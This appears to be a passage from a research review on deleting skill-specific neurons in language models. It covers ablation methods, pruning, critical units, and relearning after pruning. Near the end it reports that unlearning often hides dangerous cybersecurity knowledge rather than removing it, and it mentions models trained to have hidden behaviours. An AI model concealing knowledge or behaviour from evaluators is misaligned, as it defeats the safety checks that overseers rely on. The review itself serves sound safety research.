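Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons influence the model's answers. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they applied counterfactual ablation to the top 0.1% of neurons for one task while the model did the other. Because the two tasks always differed, the results can't come from neurons that only happened to score well on particular examples.

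Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. Formal reasoning again has the most influence on the first average, which drops to 19.1 points if all four domains are weighted equally. The table shows the results for each domain, in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons' effect on its other tasks | Its neurons' effect on other domains | Other domains' neurons' effect on it |
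| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | −20.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | −32.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | −16.0 | −4.1 | −4.2 |
| Social reasoning | −7.9 | −2.0 | −3.7 |

Language is the most clearly separate domain. Its neurons have almost no effect on reasoning, and the reasoning neurons have almost no effect on language, which is a strong crossover double dissociation. The evidence for separate social-reasoning neurons is much weaker. These neurons reduced accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, and neither comparison with other domains was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15). The social tasks range from guessing emotions to judging whether an action is moral, and may have little in common.

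The result for language seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing in words once their language units were gone, but the two studies intervened on very different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues erased entries of the residual stream, which destroys information that every later layer might use. Han and colleagues changed a small set of neurons chosen for their effect at the last token, where the model selects between forms such as "man" and "men". Neurons that help process the earlier part of a question could easily be missing from that set. These language neurons are therefore better described as neurons for choosing the right word or ending than for understanding language.

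### Misleading values and missing ones

Counterfactual ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its value from a different problem, which can mislead the model and do more harm than removing the neuron. When the problem is 86 + 15, for example, activations from 86 + 16 favour the wrong answer. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model uses these neurons, but not that it would fail without them. In Li and Janson's terms, the swap combines deletion with spoofing.

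Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B using averages and zeros instead of the misleading values. The middle three columns show the drop, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Misleading values | Averages | Zeros | Zeros, other domains' tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
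| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Each domain's neurons still matter more for its own tasks. Zeroing them lowered performance in other domains by less than a point, so counterfactual ablation doesn't seem to have understated that harm by much.

But the effect is much smaller. Removing the top 0.1% of neurons for one formal task lowers the model's score on other formal tasks by only about 6 points, and for social reasoning the loss is 1.5 points. The headline result is therefore strong evidence that these neurons influence performance in their domain, but weak evidence that performance depends on them. Deleting the neurons for mathematics would leave the model still good at mathematics.

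One reason is that each list comes from a single task. Two tasks in a domain share only about 23% of their top neurons, so a list made for multiplication misses most of the neurons that matter most for logic. A developer could combine the lists for all the tasks in a domain or make each list longer. Han and colleagues tried longer lists in Qwen2.5-32B, using misleading values and weighting all four domains equally.

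| Share of neurons changed | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Going from 0.1% to 5% more than doubles the damage to the target domain but multiplies the damage to other domains by eight. This fits the overlap figures, which show that the lists for different domains become more alike as they grow.

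In one example, Han and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores across all the tasks in a domain, set the top 5% of neurons to zero, and asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When the physical reasoning neurons were removed instead, it wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions. This was only one question put to one model. Running the same deletion on all 46 tasks would show how much of a domain's ability a developer can remove this way.

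### The comparison with the brain

Han and colleagues conclude that the organization of these models mirrors that of the human brain. But they recorded no brain activity, and they acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have not been tested directly in people. They assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists already believe about each brain network, so the labels are informed hypotheses.

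The clustering result supports the labels because it recovered most of the four groups from the neurons alone. But the algorithm was set to find exactly four groups. Without that constraint, it might have found three, or separated arithmetic from code. Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that some boundaries are uncertain. Both studies count naming a word's category as a language task, but when Hanna and colleagues clustered circuits by overlap, the circuit for that task was grouped with those for functional tasks.

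The models also resemble the brain in function but not in layout. Brain networks occupy particular regions, whereas the neurons for different domains in these models lie side by side in the same layers. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* instead describes language models as lacking the highly localized specialization of some biological systems, and likens their clusters of skills to the more distributed organization of bird and small mammal brains. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an overlap of 23% within domains and 6% across them is compatible with both "modular" and "distributed".

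### Why the domains might separate

Specialization in the brain may save energy, since active neurons use a lot of it and a specialized brain needs only a few for each task. Han and colleagues argue that this can't explain specialization in language models, because nothing in their training penalizes active neurons. They propose that specialization prevents interference between computations, which can happen in two ways.

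Sharing neurons between skills could cause interference during processing. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require a model to track what a suspect believes, whether a bullet could have passed through a window, and how the sentence began. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Sharing neurons could also cause interference during learning, because a change to the weights that improves one skill may damage another. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1980s.

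Both are plausible, but the evidence so far shows only that specialization exists. The argument against energy is less decisive than it looks. Li and colleagues found that ReLU networks become sparse even when trained on random labels, so training can favour inactive neurons without an explicit penalty. In Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, the same two tasks became separable with some activation functions but not with others. Interference between tasks can't be the whole explanation if it leads to specialization in one design and not in another.

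In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided a pretrained model's layers into four expert modules based on brain networks and trained each to specialize. Ablating a module substantially lowered scores on the benchmarks that need its specialty. This shows that developers can produce separate modules, but it doesn't explain why they would arise without such training.

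A better test of interference during processing would be to train several small models on the same passages about people, objects and numbers. Some models would be trained on documents that each cover one subject, and others on documents that mix the subjects. If the explanation is right, the models trained on mixed documents should develop more separate neurons, because only they have to handle several subjects at once.

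Interference during learning is easier to test because the test can use existing models. A researcher could fine-tune one of the six models on a single task and measure how much it forgets of the other 45. Performance should change most, for better or worse, on the tasks that share the most top neurons with the trained task, and stay nearly the same on tasks with little overlap. If forgetting were unrelated to overlap, the learning half of the explanation would fail, because separate neurons would not be protecting skills from one another.

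## What is lost when skill-specific units are switched off

A clean removal would take one skill out of a model and leave everything else as it was. Checking for this takes three measurements:

- *Loss on the target skill, in several formats.* A model that fails a multiple-choice test of programming may only have lost the ability to match answers to letters. It should also fail when it has to write a program or predict what one prints.
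- *Collateral damage*, on as many other tasks as possible, especially those most closely related to the target.
- *Damage from ablating equally many random neurons*, averaged over several draws.

Suppose a model scores 70% on the target skill and averages 80% on five other tasks. After a researcher zeroes 2,000 neurons, it scores 30% on the target skill and averages 75% on the others. The target score has dropped 40 points, eight times the 5-point drop on the other tasks. To judge this result, the researcher would need to compare it with the effect of zeroing 2,000 random neurons.

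| | Target loss | Loss on other tasks | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen neurons | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| After subtracting random damage of 5 and 5 | 35 | 0 | undefined |
| After subtracting random damage of 30 and 2 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| A much weaker ablation | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |

In the second row, the removal is nearly ideal. In the third, the target skill is fragile, and it would have lost most of the 40 points whichever neurons the researcher had removed. The last row has the best ratio in the table, but the model has kept almost all of the skill. Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is small. Han and colleagues give a ratio of 44.3 for their language neurons, whose removal lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. If those scores had fallen by a full point, the ratio would have been about 20, but hardly anyone using the model would have noticed the difference.

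The average drop of 5 points could mean a loss of 5 points on every task, or 25 points on one task and none on the others. How much ability the 40-point drop represents depends on the test. Guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so a fall from 70% to 30% removes 89% of the model's lead over guessing. If the test is to write working programs, where guessing scores nothing, the same fall leaves the model with 43% of its original score.

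### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to delete a whole skill, handling computer code, from models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method needs one collection of text that exemplifies the skill to forget and another that exemplifies what the model should retain. If I(D, n) is the average size of neuron n's activation on collection D, ignoring signs, the neuron's score is

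score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.30 on code and 0.05 on general text scores about 6. One that averages 2.0 on code and 1.0 on general text scores only 2, so the method deletes it later, although it may well do more for code.

Researchers recorded activations over 100,000 token predictions, zeroed the weights of the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, and tested the model. They then repeated the process on the pruned model, deleting another 2% each time, for 50 rounds in all. They rescored the remaining neurons in each round because other neurons may take over the work of deleted ones. In OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, deleting the neurons in a single step worked slightly better at first, but with heavier pruning, accuracy on code sometimes rose as more neurons were deleted.

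In the larger OPT-6.7B, accuracy at predicting the next token had fallen by about 35% on code when it had fallen by 5% on general text. By the time code accuracy was down 80%, accuracy on general text was down about 20%. Perplexity on general text doubled when perplexity on code rose 64-fold. This doubling is a large loss, because the model then gives the correct token half as much probability as before, on geometric average.

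So the method is selective, but removing most of the skill also considerably reduces performance on other text. The measurements also leave some doubt about what was removed. Code files are full of brackets, licence notices and repeated variable names, and a model can become less accurate on all of these without losing the ability to program. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning deletes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code. An average over general text could likewise hide a severe loss in a small part of it, such as mathematics.

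Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. Switching off feed-forward neurons usually removed one skill more selectively than switching off units in the attention sublayers. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on text was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention units. In Pythia-1.4B the gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pythia is the only one of the four language models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized. This is only a hypothesis, because they had expected the opposite and the models differ in other ways too.

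### What replaces the activation

Selective pruning sets activations to zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero with other replacement values. They chose half of the units in the attention sublayers at random and replaced their activations in four ways. The table shows how often three of the models still predicted the right token.

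| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| The unit's most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Its average | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Its values on random or generated text | 26–30% | 18–27% | 16–25% |

A unit fixed at any constant carries no information about the input, so any difference in damage between the three constants comes from how much each disturbs the model. Setting the units to zero lowered Mistral-7B's score by 12.0 points, and setting them to their most common values lowered it by 8.8, so at least a quarter of the damage from zeroing did not come from lost information. Replacing the units' values with ones from unrelated text lowered scores by 33 to 42 points because it also inserted false information.

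The choice between zeros and averages may matter less for a small set of well-chosen units. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Ablating five random heads lowered it by 6.0%. But in reward models, which score other models' answers during training, averages gave more variable results than zeros, according to *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026).

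### Neurons for programming languages

Programming languages are a hard test of specificity, because loops, variables and functions work in much the same way in most of them. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for units specific to C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialized in code. They scored each unit n for each language L by

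PLS(n, L) = average over code samples of |aₙ| × |∂loss/∂aₙ|

where aₙ is the unit's activation. A unit counted as specific to a language if its score there was at least 1.5 times its second-highest score, and they kept the top 1% by score. They included units in the attention sublayers, which is why their percentages imply about 1.4 million units in Llama-3.1-8B, three times its number of feed-forward neurons.

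They then set each language's units to zero and had the models write programs for HumanEval-X, which has the same 164 problems in every language. A problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes all the tests. The intact Llama solved between 35% and 49% of the problems, depending on the language. The table below shows the change relative to the intact model, with the change from zeroing the same number of random units in brackets.

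| Units zeroed in Llama-3.1-8B | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C++ (2,290) | −86% (−35%) | −36% (−15%) | +4% (−21%) | −28% (−30%) | −24% (−39%) |
| Java (1,008) | −9% (−24%) | −44% (+4%) | −3% (−1%) | +2% (−21%) | +12% (−10%) |
| Python (4,656) | −38% (−23%) | −26% (−19%) | −83% (−18%) | −23% (−11%) | −78% (−9%) |
| Go (315) | −19% (−10%) | 0% (+9%) | −4% (+4%) | −88% (−5%) | +7% (+4%) |
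| Shared by all (12,087) | −100% (−69%) | −100% (−67%) | −100% (−54%) | −100% (−77%) | −100% (−70%) |

Zeroing Llama's 1,148 JavaScript units lowered its JavaScript score by 43%, compared with 2% for random units, and raised its Python score. These are the results for Qwen, which solved 98% of the problems in JavaScript and 71% to 79% in the other languages when intact:

| Units zeroed in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
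| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C++ (1,931) | −49% (−8%) | −24% (−1%) | −10% (+1%) | −17% (−1%) | −13% (−1%) |
| Java (1,809) | −6% (+1%) | −48% (−6%) | −5% (−2%) | −13% (+1%) | 0% (−1%) |
| Python (9,400) | −5% (−19%) | −21% (−22%) | −43% (−29%) | −4% (−27%) | −1% (−16%) |
| Go (6,110) | −5% (−12%) | −13% (−14%) | −7% (−13%) | −94% (−19%) | −6% (−10%) |
| JavaScript (1,463) | −10% (−1%) | −3% (+1%) | −12% (0%) | −2% (−1%) | −19% (−4%) |
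| Shared by all (27,086) | −100% (−68%) | −100% (−63%) | −100% (−60%) | −100% (−69%) | −100% (−49%) |

The loss was most selective for the programming language Go. In Llama, switching off 315 Go-specific units cut the Go score from 34.8% to 4.3%, while switching off the same number of random units left it at 32.9%. In Qwen, switching off the Go-specific units cut the Go score from 71.3% to 4.3%, and every other language lost less than it did when random units were switched off.

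Zeroing Python units lowered JavaScript performance by 77.6% in Llama but by only 1.2% in Qwen. Yin and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data explain the gap. The selection rule may also have contributed, because a unit can qualify with a JavaScript score two-thirds of its Python score. Some of Llama's "Python" units may therefore be nearly as important for JavaScript.

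Qwen's Python units are less necessary than the 43% drop implies, although they look very specific. Switching them off lowered the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9%, but switching off random units lowered it to 54.9%, so only 11 points of the loss are due to the choice of units. In Llama, the figure is 30 points. Qwen's 98% on JavaScript is also suspiciously high, since it often failed the same problems in the other languages. If the JavaScript tests are easier to pass, they may miss some of the damage.

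Switching off 2,290 random units in Llama lowered the C++ score by 35%, but switching off 4,656 lowered it by only 23%. Switching off more units should not do less harm, so these results probably depend heavily on which units were in each draw. Several draws per row would have made the comparison more reliable.

Yin and colleagues also tried an older method called LAPE, which selects units that are active in few languages, regardless of their effect on the output. Zeroing LAPE's Python units in Llama lowered Python performance by 8% and JavaScript performance by 36%, while zeroing its JavaScript units raised JavaScript performance by 15%. A unit can therefore be active mainly on one language without being necessary for it.

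All of these tests involve writing short programs, so they don't show whether a model without its Go units can still explain or debug Go, or whether it has become worse at anything other than programming.

### Units that every skill needs

The bottom row of each table shows the effect of ablating units that all the languages use. In some models, ablating a far smaller set has the same effect. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (presented at ICLR 2026), Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a short text's input vectors 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units from the top of the ranking until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

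In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, switching off between 3 and 45 units was enough to severely impair the model. In Qwen2.5-72B, switching off three units raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. In three models of around 70 billion parameters, switching off such units reduced scores to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered science, programming, mathematics, factual questions and following instructions. One benchmark has four-option questions, on which random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of zero means that the models no longer gave answers in the required form. It doesn't show how much knowledge they retained.

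Ablating all of a model's critical units does far more damage than ablating most of them. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical units and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Ablating any three of the units raised perplexity to at most 24.9, but ablating all four raised it to 1.6 million.

Most of these units belong to the down-projection, the matrix that holds the outgoing weights of a layer's neurons, so they seem to be entries of the sublayer's output vector and not neurons in the usual sense. Ablating ten units that feed into the down-projection raised the same model's perplexity to only 74. But any method that ranks all of a model's units together could select critical ones.

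In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar sets by looking for units that are strongly active on four very different prompts. These units, which they call keystone neurons, are rows and columns of both attention and feed-forward matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of more than a million units reduced scores on four benchmarks to zero, while zeroing 90 random ones lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Replacing the 90 activations with their averages also reduced every benchmark score to zero, so the units don't merely supply a large constant.

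Zeroing 126 keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B had the same effect on the benchmarks, but perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. A model can apparently fail every benchmark while still predicting text fairly well. Zeroing 126 random neurons in the same model also lowered a mathematics score, from 94.2% to 63.8%.

A developer who wants to remove one skill, such as programming, has to exclude the units it shares with other skills before pruning. Deleting shared units can reduce programming performance to zero, which looks like a perfect removal, but it ruins the model's other abilities too. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) may contain an example. Models came close to failure when about 5% of their neurons, those most selective for a target task, were deleted, and collapsed completely at about 10%. The paper treats this as strong evidence of task-specific neurons. But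 the models also produced incoherent text, which suggests that the deletion damaged much more than the target skill.

Selective pruning offers some protection, because a unit that is equally active on both collections of text has a score near 1. But this works poorly when the collections are similar. To make Llama 2 less toxic, Pochinkov and Schoots compared its activations on toxic and civil comments and deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention units at each step. The first step barely changed the model's MMLU score, from 33.6% to 33.0%. After the second, the score was 0% and perplexity was above 100,000. They suspected that the second step had deleted a few critical neurons with very large activations.

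A developer who excludes the most active units from deletion may still remove critical ones. When Qin and colleagues ranked units by activation alone, ablating the top 1,000 raised perplexity much less than ablating the handful of critical units they had identified. The developer should therefore also test the model on ordinary text and several unrelated benchmarks with all the units marked for deletion switched off at once, because most of the damage comes from removing critical units together.

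### Decodable but not detachable

Even with the shared units set aside, the remaining neurons may not separate by skill. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested three existing language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They compared dividing a model's abilities into four academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) with dividing them into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

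For each neuron they calculated the share of its activity that belongs to each domain:

share(n, d) = I(d, n) / (sum of I over all four domains)

A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% in every domain. The study excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons, zeroed the 2% with the highest shares for each domain, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing a random 2%.

The separation was very clear for languages and code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons did more than 60% of their work in one domain. Armstrong and colleagues measured the damage from removing them in nats, the unit of loss based on the natural logarithm. A rise of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Zeroing a domain's neurons raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, while the average change on the other domains was between −0.06 and +0.01 nats. In Mistral-7B,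 zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 nats on English.

The paper's headline ratio of 595 to 1 adds little to this because its denominator is an average close to zero, in which harmful and beneficial effects may have cancelled out. Llama's ratio is only 37 to 1, even though switching off its neurons also did no harm on average in the other domains.

For academic subjects, not one of the 939,008 neurons exceeded a share of 60%, yet a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. A classifier can add up differences that are tiny in any one neuron. Suppose a neuron's average activation differs between biology and physics by a tenth of a standard deviation. A threshold on that neuron alone sorts 52% of questions correctly. If 1,000 such neurons vary independently, their sum separates the subjects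 by 0.1 × √1,000, or 3.2 standard deviations, and sorts 94% of questions correctly. Each of those neurons is nearly as active in physics as in biology, so deleting them would probably hurt both.

When Armstrong and colleagues deleted a subject's neurons, accuracy fell by 0.12 to 0.18 on that subject and by 0.03 to 0.08 on others. These figures seem to be fractions of 1, which would make the losses 12 to 18 points and 3 to 8 points. The paper overstates the result by describing the damage as flat. The neurons are somewhat specific to their subject, though deleting them harms other subjects far too much to remove one subject cleanly. Because the study ranked neurons by activity, it may also have missed some that matter for a subject without being especially active on it. Han and colleagues, who ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, did find some separation between kinds of reasoning.

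The code neurons show why the choice of control tasks matters. Deleting them hardly affected the loss on English, Spanish or Chinese text, so they looked perfectly specific. Armstrong and colleagues then tested the models on 150 problems from GSM8K, with these results:

| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
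| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Deleting code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than deleting random neurons did, although the problems are written in English. With only 150 problems and one random draw per model, differences of a few points aren't meaningful, and Qwen's score even rose when random neurons were deleted, but the effect of deleting code neurons is too large and consistent to dismiss. Deleting Chinese neurons also lowered Llama's score by 10 points, so even the neurons for different natural languages weren't fully separate in every model.

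Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate neurons form only for skills whose training texts use mostly different tokens. Chinese and English texts have few tokens in common, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs. This fits their results, but they didn't vary any model's training data. Testing the idea would require training two copies of a model, one of them with every word in its biology texts replaced by a token that appears nowhere else. If the explanation is right, only that copy should develop separable biology neurons.

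### Keeping one skill and deleting the rest

A developer could also keep the units a skill needs and delete others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B to a model that only predicts Python code. They used gradients to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron matters for Python and deleted those that seemed to matter least.

When Michaud and colleagues deleted the neurons they ranked as least important for Python, the model's loss on Python rose quickly, even with relatively few deletions. If Python depended on a small, separate set of neurons, deleting most of the others would not have affected it. Further training on Python repaired the damage, but after a moderate amount of training, models that had lost random neurons did just as well as those pruned by the ranking. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model's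 neurons don't divide into "Python" and "non-Python" groups, or at least not into groups that their ranking can identify.

This doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues' finding that a few thousand units are especially important for Python in a larger Llama model. Deleting the top-ranked units does great damage if they are necessary, but deleting the lowest-ranked units is harmless only if the top ones are also nearly sufficient, which is a much stronger requirement. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python, so nobody knows which other skills those models had lost.

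Michaud and colleagues tested the effect of deleting neurons in small artificial networks that had learned two families of tasks. Each task is to decide whether certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd or even number of 1s. Each family has three simple tasks and a composite task that combines them. They deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one composite task recoverable. In many networks the other composite task also remained partly recoverable, though this varied with the random seed.

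The tasks became separable when they first trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights:

penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron n), summed over all neurons

A training penalty pushed all the weights of an unneeded neuron towards zero together. After this training, the network could be pruned more heavily, and the unwanted task was no longer recoverable at any level of pruning. Skills that are entangled in an ordinary network may therefore still be separable if the developer changes the network before pruning it.

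Training a narrow model from the start avoids the problems of removing units, but may not work for complex skills. In a related experiment, none of 40 small networks learned a composite task from examples of that task alone, but 27 of 40 learned it when the training data also included its simpler component tasks. Michaud and colleagues point out that this example is contrived, and that some narrow systems, such as those in self-driving cars, don't need broad training.

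### The cleanest removals

Natural languages have so far been the easiest skills to remove without damaging others. With its Chinese neurons switched off, Mistral-7B could barely predict Chinese text, but its English and school mathematics were essentially unharmed. The programming language Go is almost as separable, though removing it lowered performance in another programming language by up to 19%. Removing code as a whole does more damage, eliminating either a fifth of the accuracy on general text or much of the model's school mathematics. Python separates well from JavaScript in one model and hardly at all in another, and academic subjects separate poorly in every model tested.

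The skills at the top of this list differ from those at the bottom in having distinctive tokens, which suggests that dangerous skills may be harder to remove. Instructions for making a pathogen consist of ordinary English and the vocabulary of legitimate biology, so they resemble text in an academic subject much more than text in Chinese.

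## Whether a removed skill stays removed

Ablating a dangerous skill may not remove it permanently. Other parts of the model may compensate immediately, so that the skill never quite disappears, or the model may relearn the skill when someone trains it further. A developer can detect compensation before releasing the model, because it happens in the same run as the ablation and affects the test scores. Relearning is harder to prevent, since anyone with a copy of the weights can train them.

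### Compensation within a single run

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation, also called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it unfinished statements of fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays, and measured the importance of each sublayer in two ways:

- Its direct contribution is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer.
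- Its ablation effect is the amount by which that score falls when researchers replace the sublayer's output with its output on a different prompt.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. The effect should have been at least as large, because ablation removes that contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

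Later layers partly compensated when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention sublayer in layer 18. The attention sublayer in layer 20 added more to the answer's score than before, and late feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layer 18 adds 3.0 to the score, layer 20 adds 1.0, and the feed-forward sublayers subtract 2.0, for a total of 2.0. After the ablation, layer 20 adds 2.0 and the feed-forward sublayers subtract 1.5, which leaves 0.5. The score has fallen by 1.5, half of layer 18's direct contribution.

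This model's developers didn't use dropout, which trains a model to cope with missing units, so dropout can't be the explanation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests another. It reports that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, which means the later one would cancel about a fifth of the earlier one if both vectors were equally long. When Patrawala and colleagues changed a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction accordingly. Deleting a contribution should therefore also delete part of its correction, so the model would lose less than the size of the contribution implies. These results don't show how much of a skill survives an ablation.

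These results concern whole layers and sublayers, not individual neurons. Neurons in the same feed-forward sublayer can't respond to one another's removal, because they all compute their activations from the same input, but neurons in later layers can. Removing any one of Goodfire's six "an" neurons barely changed the model's output, which might be due to self-repair, or to redundancy if the other five were already enough. Measuring whether the other five neurons' activations rise after the ablation would distinguish these explanations.

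The developer has to ablate a group of neurons and its likely substitutes together. If the skill is gone with all of them off, self-repair can't restore it later, at least on the kinds of input the developer tested.

### Relearning after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They then ranked each model's units by how differently the units responded to place names and to other words, zeroed the weights of the top half, and retrained the model. Judging by their numbering, these units are entries of the residual stream rather than feed-forward neurons.

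The table gives F1 scores for all types of name. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which contains about 15,000 sentences.

| Model and units pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, place-name units | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name units | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random units | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

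After pruning, DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability to find names, then regained nearly all of it in two epochs. But it had needed only three epochs of fine-tuning to learn the task, so relearning may have been hardly any faster than learning it the first time. The result shows that half of the model can learn to find names, which is less worrying than if it had retained some of the skill. To measure how much it retained, the researchers would need to compare the pruned model with one that had never learned the task.

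The DistilGPT2 results are weak evidence about relearning, because pruning place-name units did much less damage than pruning random ones. The ranking evidently missed the units this model relied on most. The model also scored higher after eight epochs than before pruning, which suggests that the original fine-tuning stopped too early.

Lo and colleagues also looked at where the concept reappeared. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the place-name units fell from 22% to 9%, after adjusting for the number of units left in each layer, while layer 4 rose from 14% to 20% and became the largest. In DistilGPT2 the peak moved back by one layer, and in GPT-2 the units ended up fairly evenly spread. These units are the top half of a ranking for place names, and that half would exist even if the model couldn't recognize any places. The evidence that the concept returned therefore comes only from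 the F1 scores, while the shares show where it is strongest.

Units that took over the concept had often responded to similar concepts before. One unit in DistilBERT initially responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it still responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", but also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such units were primed for relearning, though they caution that the link is unclear.

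More recent evidence fits this idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in fine-tuned models, including some models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, with the same neurons in the original models. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If relearning works the same way, a deleted skill should return quickly whenever neurons with related functions survive. Deleting those neurons too would be hard, because other skills use them.

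Switch Transformer's small loss without its functional experts, measured after fine-tuning, may be another case of relearning.

### Hidden knowledge

Most attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models use unlearning rather than deleting neurons. Unlearning trains the model further until it does badly on a chosen subject. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been through unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge that could help an attacker. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

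The researchers tested the models' knowledge in more than one way and compared neurons before and after unlearning. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A controlled study in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also found that models can appear to forget information that can still be recovered.

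A model could score near chance after ablation and still have the knowledge hidden in it. A relearning test is more demanding. If the knowledge is gone, retraining should take about as long as it would for a model that never had it.

A developer can make a model that never learned a dangerous subject by leaving all text on it out of the training data and training from scratch. This approach, called data filtering, is expensive, but the resulting model provides a standard for judging any deletion. The methods that have come closest to that standard change how the model is initially trained.

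### Separating skills after pretraining

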